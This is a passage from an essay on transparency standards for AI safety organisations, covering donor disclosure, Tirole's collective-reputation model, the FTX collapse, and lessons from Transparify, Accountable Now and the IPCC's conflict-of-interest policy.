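Safety groups also aren't always the weaker side. By October, Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a quarter, while safety groups kept spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the senator who carried SB 53, and a new safety PAC called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million. Hashim and Irwin wrote that the safety coalition was willing to outspend its opponent.

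Leading the Future's troubles are some evidence for the disarmament argument, however. OpenAI's staff could pressure Greg Brockman into pulling his $25 million only because they knew he was a donor, and a safety group that names its donors could lose one in the same way. From the public's point of view, though, disclosure worked as it should. The staff had a reasonable interest in what their president was funding, and a donor who would stop giving if found out is a risk to any group that takes the money.

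The argument for privacy is much stronger for tactics. If a group announced which senators it planned to visit next week, or what its lawyers thought was the weakest part of its case, opponents could use the information immediately. Voters would gain very little from learning it early. Most tactical secrets stop mattering after the vote, so a group can keep them until then and publish a full account afterwards. A donor's name is different, because voters need it before they decide whether to believe an advertisement.

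A group that names its donors can still lobby, advertise and sue, unlike a country that disarms, which loses the means to defend itself. The group loses some protection from criticism, but silence doesn't provide that protection for long, as Encode found when Kwon brought up its funding.

### Does fear of AI encourage secrecy?

A deeper criticism is that fearing AI leads people to favour secrecy. Matthew Petti argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. In his view, a ban on uncontrolled research would leave an unaccountable monopoly in charge, and the public would lose its understanding of AI and the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known people in AI safety. In the more hopeful one, the US government puts all the AI companies under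 presidential control.

Describing a scenario isn't necessarily proposing it. Petti also treats company leaders and safety campaigners as one movement, even though the campaigners' best-known laws, including SB 53, make companies publish more. But the tension he identifies is real, because anyone who wants fewer people to be able to build the most powerful models is also asking everyone else to trust those few. Richard Ngo had already listed withheld research among the ways the safety community gathers power.

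High stakes can also distort a group's decisions about its own work. Suppose a researcher thinks that publishing a result would raise the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that is eight expected deaths, which outweighs almost any ordinary benefit of openness. But the result might also help someone fix a safety problem, so hiding it could raise the chance of extinction by just as much. Both probabilities are guesses, and a researcher who considers only the risk of publishing will nearly always decide to keep quiet.

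### A test for withholding

A group that wants to keep something private can ask who disclosure would harm, how long the danger would last, and whether an independent reader could check the material on the public's behalf. The answers differ a lot between kinds of information.

| Information | Who would suffer | For how long | Who could check it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to make a model help with a weapon | Possibly anyone | Perhaps for good | Government specialists and the developer |
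| Questions in a mathematics test for AI | People who rely on the scores | Until the test retires | A second evaluator |
| The maker of an unreleased model | Mainly the company | Until release | A regulator |
| Names of people who gave $50 | The donors | Perhaps for years | An accountant |
| A fallback position on a bill | The group's campaign | Until the vote | Nobody needs to, if the group publishes it afterwards |
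| A grant that failed | Mainly the funder's reputation | Until people forget | Nobody, because the funder should publish it |

Harm to the group's own reputation should count for very little as a reason for secrecy, because outsiders most need protection from the group's wish to avoid embarrassment. If disclosing a failed grant would also embarrass a young researcher, the funder can describe the failure without naming her.

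The group must not choose the independent reader for their friendliness or be able to punish them for an unwelcome answer. A retired judge could read a donor list, and a biologist with a security clearance could review a test. The reader should publish a short statement of what they saw and whether it supports the group's public claims. The group should also say what kind of information it has withheld and why, so that people know there is something to check. SB 53 requires this of companies that redact their safety documents.

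A large donor with something to lose is the hardest case. Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives $5 million to a research nonprofit, which is 30 per cent of its income, and would probably lose her job if her employer found out. The harm would fall on her and could last as long as she stays in the industry. An independent reader could confirm who she is, whether she owns shares in the companies the nonprofit writes about, and whether she had any say in its findings. The nonprofit could then publish everything except her name and employer, so its readers would know roughly how far to discount its work.

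This solution would fail if she gave the same $5 million for election advertisements, because voters have to assess for themselves who is trying to influence them, and a retired judge can't do that for them. Before she donates, the group should tell her that it will publish her name. If she can't accept that, it should offer to spend the money on research instead.

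## Why should conduct go beyond what the law requires, and how far?

American law lets a research nonprofit say nothing in public about a $5 million donor, so one that publishes everything except her name and employer has done more than the law requires. Disclosure law is written for ordinary charities. A charity that digs wells might waste its donors' money or overpay its director, so its tax return shows what it spends and what its leaders earn. *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI, points out that people mostly ask how aid charities spend their money, but ask who funds think tanks. American charity law covers spending in detail and lets most charities keep donors' names private, even though the source of the money matters more for a group that advises legislators.

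Safety organisations also urged AI companies to publish safety frameworks before any state required them. If "we obey the law" was a poor answer from OpenAI in 2024, it is also a poor one from a safety group governed by outdated law. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI builds the hazardous systems. But campaigners in other fields have accepted the same test. Corporate Europe Observatory (2020), which campaigns against hidden lobbying in Brussels, posts ten years of accounts and tells the EU's lobbying register more than its guidelines require, because "it is vital that we lead by example". It says on Transparify's *Featured Five-Star Transparency* page that it forced the think tank EPICENTER to reveal that all its funding and staff came from another think tank. If Corporate Europe Observatory had hidden its own funders, EPICENTER could have embarrassed it.

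Suspicion also hurts some organisations more than others. A food bank can still hand out food if people distrust its director, but an evaluator's report is nearly worthless if nobody believes it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has the same problem. Its conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) is therefore meant to keep its authors out of any position that might lead a reasonable person to "discount or dismiss" their work, even if they are perfectly objective.

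AI safety researchers have met this kind of suspicion from other academics. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared it in the publication Transformer to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A duty to avoid every appearance of bias would have no limit, because opponents can invent grounds for suspicion. But a group can reasonably be expected to address grounds that a fair-minded stranger would notice, such as a donor's shares in the company under review.

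### Tirole's model of shared reputation

A safety group can also suffer for what other groups have done. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) presents what he called a first attempt at a formal model of this. The working-paper version (Tirole, 1993) applies the model to corruption, but it also fits the case of a senator's aide and a series of advocacy groups fairly well.

Each time the aide meets a group, she can rely on it heavily, for example by using its draft clause, or just listen to its views. Relying on it helps her more than listening does if the group is honest, but hurts her more if it isn't. Some groups never mislead anyone, some always do, and the rest are opportunists, who weigh what they would gain by misleading her now against the trust they might lose later. She may have heard about a group's past misconduct, but her information is patchy, so she also judges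 the group by how similar groups usually behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this second judgement matters. Suppose outsiders find out about half of the groups that have misled someone.

| Share of groups that have misled someone | Share of those that outsiders find out about | Chance that a group with a clean record has misled someone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 ÷ 95, about 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 30 ÷ 70, about 43% |
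| 60% | 90% | 6 ÷ 46, about 13% |

In the first row, 90 of every 100 groups are honest and 5 have got away with something, so a clean record is good evidence of honesty. In the second row, the same record is weak evidence. An opportunist in the first field has a reason to stay honest, because people will trust it if it does. In the second field, honesty earns so little trust that an opportunist may as well mislead people, which confirms their suspicion. The two fields could start with the same mix of honest and opportunistic groups and still end up in different states because of their histories.

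A brief lapse can therefore do lasting damage. Tirole supposes that the gains from cheating rise for one period and everyone who can be tempted cheats. Those with a stained record then have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but outsiders can't tell them from the old members, so they face years of suspicion whatever they do. If members leave slowly enough, the newcomers cheat too, and each new generation faces the same suspicion. In his example, a short crackdown doesn't restore trust, because trust recovers only after a minimum number of periods without cheating. Tirole says he has no general proof that reputations fall faster than they rise.

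AI safety groups differ from his anonymous agents in ways that should help the groups. There are few such groups, an aide may know several personally, and a new one can prove when it began. But a group founded last year with a familiar funder and staff from older groups won't look very new to the aide.

In the third row of the table, a group makes its conduct so easy to check that outsiders would discover misconduct 90 per cent of the time. The chance that its clean record is misleading then drops from 43 per cent to 13, while the figure for less open groups in the same field stays at 43. An honest group gains most from being easy to check when people distrust its field, so it has a reason to exceed the law even if nobody else does.

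### The chance of a scandal among twenty groups

Suppose there are 20 well-known safety groups, and each has a 3 per cent chance of a serious scandal in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one scandal in a year is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent, and over five years it rises to about 95 per cent. The 3 per cent is a guess, but the groups would have to behave remarkably well to avoid a scandal for long.

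If all 20 groups cut their risk to 1 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one scandal would fall from 46 per cent to 18 per cent. If only one group did so, the chance would fall by about one percentage point. A director who pays for better controls bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit to the field's reputation goes to the other 19 groups. The groups have a reason to agree on a common standard, because each will do too little alone.

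The groups aren't fully independent, since they share donors, friends and former employers. This makes a year without any scandal more likely than the calculation implies, but a bad year would probably involve several groups.

### What the collapse of FTX did to the field

In November 2022, one donor's fraud affected many groups at once. The FTX Future Fund had begun giving away Sam Bankman-Fried's money that February. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* reports that the fund distributed $132 million in 262 grants in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety research. When FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy, the fund's whole team resigned, saying the fund probably couldn't honour its commitments and raising doubts about where the money had come from. According to the wiki, about $160 million in promised grants never arrived.

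Open Philanthropy then paused most of its grants for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI, though it kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants. The scandal was one reason for the pause. Another, according to Longterm Wiki, was a fall in the price of Meta's shares, on which the fortune of Open Philanthropy's main donors depended. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people whose FTX money had never arrived and from people who wanted to set theirs aside for the exchange's creditors. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individuals change careers after losing their grants.

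Most of these people had done nothing wrong and had no way of discovering the fraud. FTX's professional investors missed it too, so a grantee that published its donors and reasoning in full would still have lost its money. It might have limited the harm by refusing to let one new donor supply most of its budget, or by keeping a reserve in case it had to give the money back.

The money had affected conduct before the collapse. The forum post *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition* reports that the field was starting to attract grifters, and that people said openly that anyone who claimed to care about the right causes could get "free money". A funder that checked results and published them would have been a less attractive target.

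The damage to the field's reputation is harder to measure than the lost grants, but it has lasted longer. Three years after the collapse, critics who mapped the field's funding still listed Bankman-Fried among the main donors. A safety group founded in 2024 never took his money, but it may still be distrusted because of him, just as newcomers in Tirole's model are distrusted because of what earlier members did.

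### Habryka on whether the movement has more integrity than others

In 2025 one writer hoped that people in AI safety would keep high standards of integrity and honour, and said that as long as they did, the writer would be proud to belong to the community, whatever the super PACs said about it. Habryka replied that the community didn't have especially much of either quality and shouldn't take credit for them. Asked to compare it with nine other kinds of group, including political parties, startups, churches and the US military, he guessed that people were more likely to encounter deliberate attempts to mislead them in AI safety than in almost any of the others. He thought only AI companies and the military called for more wariness.

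He thought people in AI safety were capable and determined and shared intense beliefs, but were not unusually wicked. In his view, many of them judged actions too simply by their expected results, and when they decided that an official or a donor needed to believe something, they made a plan and carried it out. He thought most politicians and churches, by contrast, put surprisingly little effort into changing what any particular person believes.

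Several people objected. One called the claim wild, since religions promote false beliefs and politicians are famous for lying. Another said that in ten years in the community they had never seen anybody plan to mislead people. Their organisation, which explains AI risk to policymakers, plans its communication carefully and tests explanations on volunteers, but it says what its staff believe and how unsure they are. Habryka replied that most people plan their communication without that honesty. He suspected that the objector had avoided the worst parts of the community or defined it too narrowly to include them. A third person thought self-deception was the more common problem, because people who find a claim useful stop asking whether it is true.

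Habryka's ranking is an impression, offered without data. He said that people should be warier of capable opponents, so a group could rank badly for being competent even if it misled people no more often than a church does. He also counted AI companies' safety staff as part of the community, and thought they made up about half of it. His most prominent examples of deceptive people were Bankman-Fried and the heads of AI companies, none of whom ran a safety organisation in the sense used here. Without them the ranking might look quite different.

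The objector's experience is weak evidence too, since people who mislead others rarely tell their honest colleagues. Habryka's more modest conclusion, that the community isn't full of saints and outsiders should stay on their guard, is easier to accept. If people with ten years in the field can't agree on how honest it is, a senator's aide has no reason to take its good character on trust. A group does better to tell her about practices she can check, such as listing every gift above $5,000, than about its integrity.

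### What higher standards cost

High standards are hardest for small groups to meet. A careful outside review of a group's research might cost $40,000, which a foundation would hardly notice but which could pay half a campaigner's salary. If the public came to distrust every group that hadn't bought a review, only groups with rich backers would survive. The field would then depend even more on a few donors, although that dependence is one of the main reasons for wanting higher standards.

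High standards can also produce disclosure for show. Habryka described how one person might set a standard in good faith and another might adjust their work to score well on it, also largely in good faith, leaving outsiders with a false picture. He thought some researchers already did this to please Open Philanthropy. Hengevoss describes a related criticism of international nonprofits, that they answer first to powerful donors and regulators and only later to the people they are supposed to help. A safety group could likewise write excellent reports for its funder and tell the public very little.

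Going beyond the law can also lead a group to moralise. Talking about its own virtue annoys people, and it makes any lapse more damaging, since audiences punish people who criticise others after giving a false impression of their own conduct. The group may start to treat its critics as bad people when they are merely unconvinced. These are good reasons for a group not to praise its own conduct, but it can publish its donors without doing so.

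These objections are about how to design a standard, and none shows that the legal minimum is enough. Organisations in other fields have tried several designs, with mixed results.

### Think tanks, aid charities and the climate panel

| Scheme | What it requires | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparify | Think tanks post their donors and amounts online | Two trained raters, with an adjudicator for disputes | Transparent think tanks rose from 25 to 92 in five years |
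| Accountable Now | Member charities report on their governance, complaints and results | An independent panel, which publishes its feedback | Some real reforms, few readers, and a scandal at a leading member |
| Climate panel | Leaders and authors declare their interests in confidence | Committees made up mostly of the panel's own leaders | Full compliance, but many forms that said almost nothing |

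Transparify gives think tanks up to five stars for showing who funds them. A think tank earns five by naming every donor and the amount given for each project. For four, it must list donors above $5,000 in fairly narrow bands and get no more than 15 per cent of its funding from anonymous donors. Naming donors without useful figures earns two. A think tank whose latest figures are three years out of date gets no stars, according to Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015* (2015). On this scale, Encode and METR would probably get two stars at most. Epoch AI would do much better, although its list of donors starts at $70,000.

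The rise from 25 transparent think tanks in 2013 to 92 in 2018 overstates the effect a little, because Transparify rated more of them over time and some asked for a rating once they knew they would do well. Even so, dozens of the original 169 became more open and only two became less so. This is some evidence that openness did them no harm, but it is weaker than CMI claims, because think tanks with awkward donors could refuse to become open, and most of those Transparify had ever rated were still not transparent in 2018.

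How Transparify got these results may be more useful than the totals. Bad scores hardly ever shamed think tanks into changing, even with another rating promised a year later, though its staff had expected them to. Personal emails and calls worked, as did national newspaper coverage and comparison with rivals in the same country. Safety groups already compare themselves with one another, so a published table of 20 of them might work well. Transparify also hoped that big donors would require openness from everyone they funded, but only two small donors had begun to encourage it. Coefficient Giving could change the behaviour of much of the AI safety field with one clause in its grant agreements, though it would be using the power that worries its critics.

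A rating can also miss deception. In 2017 Transparify had to create a new category, "deceptive", for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank that spent over £16 million a year, because the funding information on its website left out its largest donor. Transparify also rates only income, so a five-star think tank may still spend or reason badly.

**Accountable Now** asks for much more. It began as a December 2005 charter in which large international charities promised to apply to themselves "the high standards which we demand of others". Legrain, in *A flawed charter*, called it a positive first step that didn't go far enough. It later gained an independent review panel and the power to expel members. When Crack wrote up her study, it had 19 members, including Amnesty, Greenpeace and Oxfam. They paid between €1,000 and €25,000 a year, depending on their income,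 and reported on 36 facts about themselves and 20 measures of performance.

The people Crack interviewed at member charities gave good examples of what this achieved. One charity set up an anonymous whistleblowing system within two years because the panel pressed it to. Several others began to cut their carbon emissions. Thirteen of the 16 valued what they learned from other members, but seven complained about the time and money. Hardly anyone outside read the reports, and one interviewee asked whether a report that four people had read could "even remotely mean accountability". Campaigning groups also found that the rules suited charities that deliver services, because it is much easier to name the people who use a well than those who benefit from a campaign for future generations.

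In February 2018 The Times published allegations that some of Oxfam's senior staff had paid for sex with earthquake survivors in Haiti in 2011, and that Oxfam had a confidential report about it. More than 1,200 people cancelled their regular donations within three days, according to Carolei (2018), in *How is Oxfam being held accountable over the Haiti scandal*. Save the Children and other charities soon faced allegations too, and Christian Aid and ActionAid had to explain their own records. The Charity Commission later found repeated failings in how Oxfam's British branch protected people from abuse, according to its *Charity inquiry follow-up*.

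Membership of the charter neither prevented the misconduct nor exposed it. In fairness, the charter did not require members to have a complaints system until several years after the events in Haiti. Oxfam also stayed in the scheme, and Oxfam International's *Interim Report to Accountable Now Independent Review Panel* (2020) responds to the panel's recommendations from the year after the scandal broke. But a charity's own annual reports are a poor way to find what its managers want to hide. A safety group needs a channel that lets a junior employee take a complaint to someone above the director.

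Organisations can now choose a less demanding version of the scheme. Accountable Now's *Accountability Reports* page offers a short version with five main questions, including one about what the organisation learned from complaints or incidents. A small safety group could answer those in a day or two.

**The climate panel** changed its rules after mistakes came to light in its 2007 assessment, the best known being a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and critics questioned its leaders' impartiality. In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review how the panel worked. The reviewers thought the process had been successful overall, but they criticised the slow response to the errors and called for a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy, which governments adopted in 2011.

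By June 2012 all of the panel's senior leaders had handed in their forms, according to the IPCC's (2016) own review of the policy, but the committee that read the forms was worried by how little information some of them contained. Before the 2015 elections, many candidates answered the form's three questions with only "No". The committee wrote to governments and then to the candidates, and when some forms were still uninformative, it checked the answers against the candidates' CVs. It found no conflicts that it couldn't resolve. The committee had learned almost nothing from the 100 per cent compliance rate, and the current form has much more specific questions about matters such as investments, consulting work and who pays for travel.

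The committee was made up mostly of the panel's own leaders, plus two outside legal experts. In 2015 some members were candidates, so the committee had to decide that members shouldn't judge their rivals' forms.

Two features of the current policy would suit safety groups. First, it distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone stands to gain from a finding, from a bias, which is a strongly held view. An evaluator who has feared AI for ten years has a bias but not necessarily a conflict, and the remedy is to add someone who disagrees with her to the team. Second, the policy keeps the forms confidential, but if the committee lets an author with an unresolved conflict continue because nobody else can do the work, it must publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author continue. This protects colleagues' financial privacy while informing the public about the cases that matter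 most. The policy counts a pending job application as a current interest but ignores interests that have expired. That would be too lenient for AI evaluators, many of whom have recently left the companies they test.

### An illustrative standard for three kinds of organisation

The standard below is an illustration that no organisation has adopted, and its figures are guesses. It assumes that the campaign helps write laws, that a regulator relies on the evaluator, and that the funder supports a large part of the field.

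| | Five-person campaign | Evaluator | Large funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes | Donors above $5,000, with amounts and dates; its reasons for backing each bill; its whistleblowing policy | All of that, where it applies; its methods and what it couldn't test; the value of free model access; staff ties to AI companies in the past three years, including job talks | Every grant, with reasons and a forecast for large ones; how those grants turned out; its main donors' AI shares; close ties between its staff and grantees |
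| Delays | Its fallback positions and the best evidence against its bill, until the vote | Which model it is testing, until release; early findings, until a review within six months of the project's end | Grants under negotiation, until both sides sign |
| Withholds | Smaller donors' names; what officials told it in confidence | Dangerous methods; test questions still in use | Rejected applicants' names; details of private relationships |
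| Has audited | Its donor list, by an outside accountant | A sample of its tests, by another evaluator; its decisions on conflicts, by outsiders | A random sample of grants, by reviewers it doesn't fund |

The campaign's column is deliberately short. Transparify says that a think tank can usually improve its funding page in a few hours. If everything in the column took 60 hours a year, that would be less than 1 per cent of the roughly 9,000 hours that five people work. The accountant's fee is the main extra cost, and a funder could pay it for every small group it supports, as long as each group chooses its own accountant.

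The evaluator's audit is the hardest to arrange, because a second evaluator can't repeat the tests unless the AI company gives it access. The evaluator should ask for this access in its contract and, if the company refuses, say so in its report. The outsiders who review conflicts should see all the cases from the past year, including those the evaluator decided were harmless.

The funder has to give its reviewers a random sample of grants, because staff who chose the sample would be tempted to pick interesting successes and a few forgivable failures. The reviewers should also be free to publish their report without the funder's approval. A foundation that gives away $1 billion a year can afford all of this, and it has less reason than anyone else in the table not to do it.

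Some groups will have good reasons to depart from their column. A research nonprofit with a vulnerable donor could follow Transparify and take up to 15 per cent of its income from unnamed sources, provided that an independent reader checks who they are. The nonprofit in the earlier example, which gets 30 per cent of its income from one engineer, would exceed that limit. It would have to find more donors, or disclose that it exceeds the limit and explain why, as the climate panel does with conflicts it can't resolve.

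Each disclosure should carry a date, and anything more than a year old should count as missing. Someone outside the group should also check the exceptions the group reports. A group that has recorded no exceptions for several years may be very well run, but its record should still be checked, just as the climate panel's committee had good reason to look again at forms on which every answer was "No".
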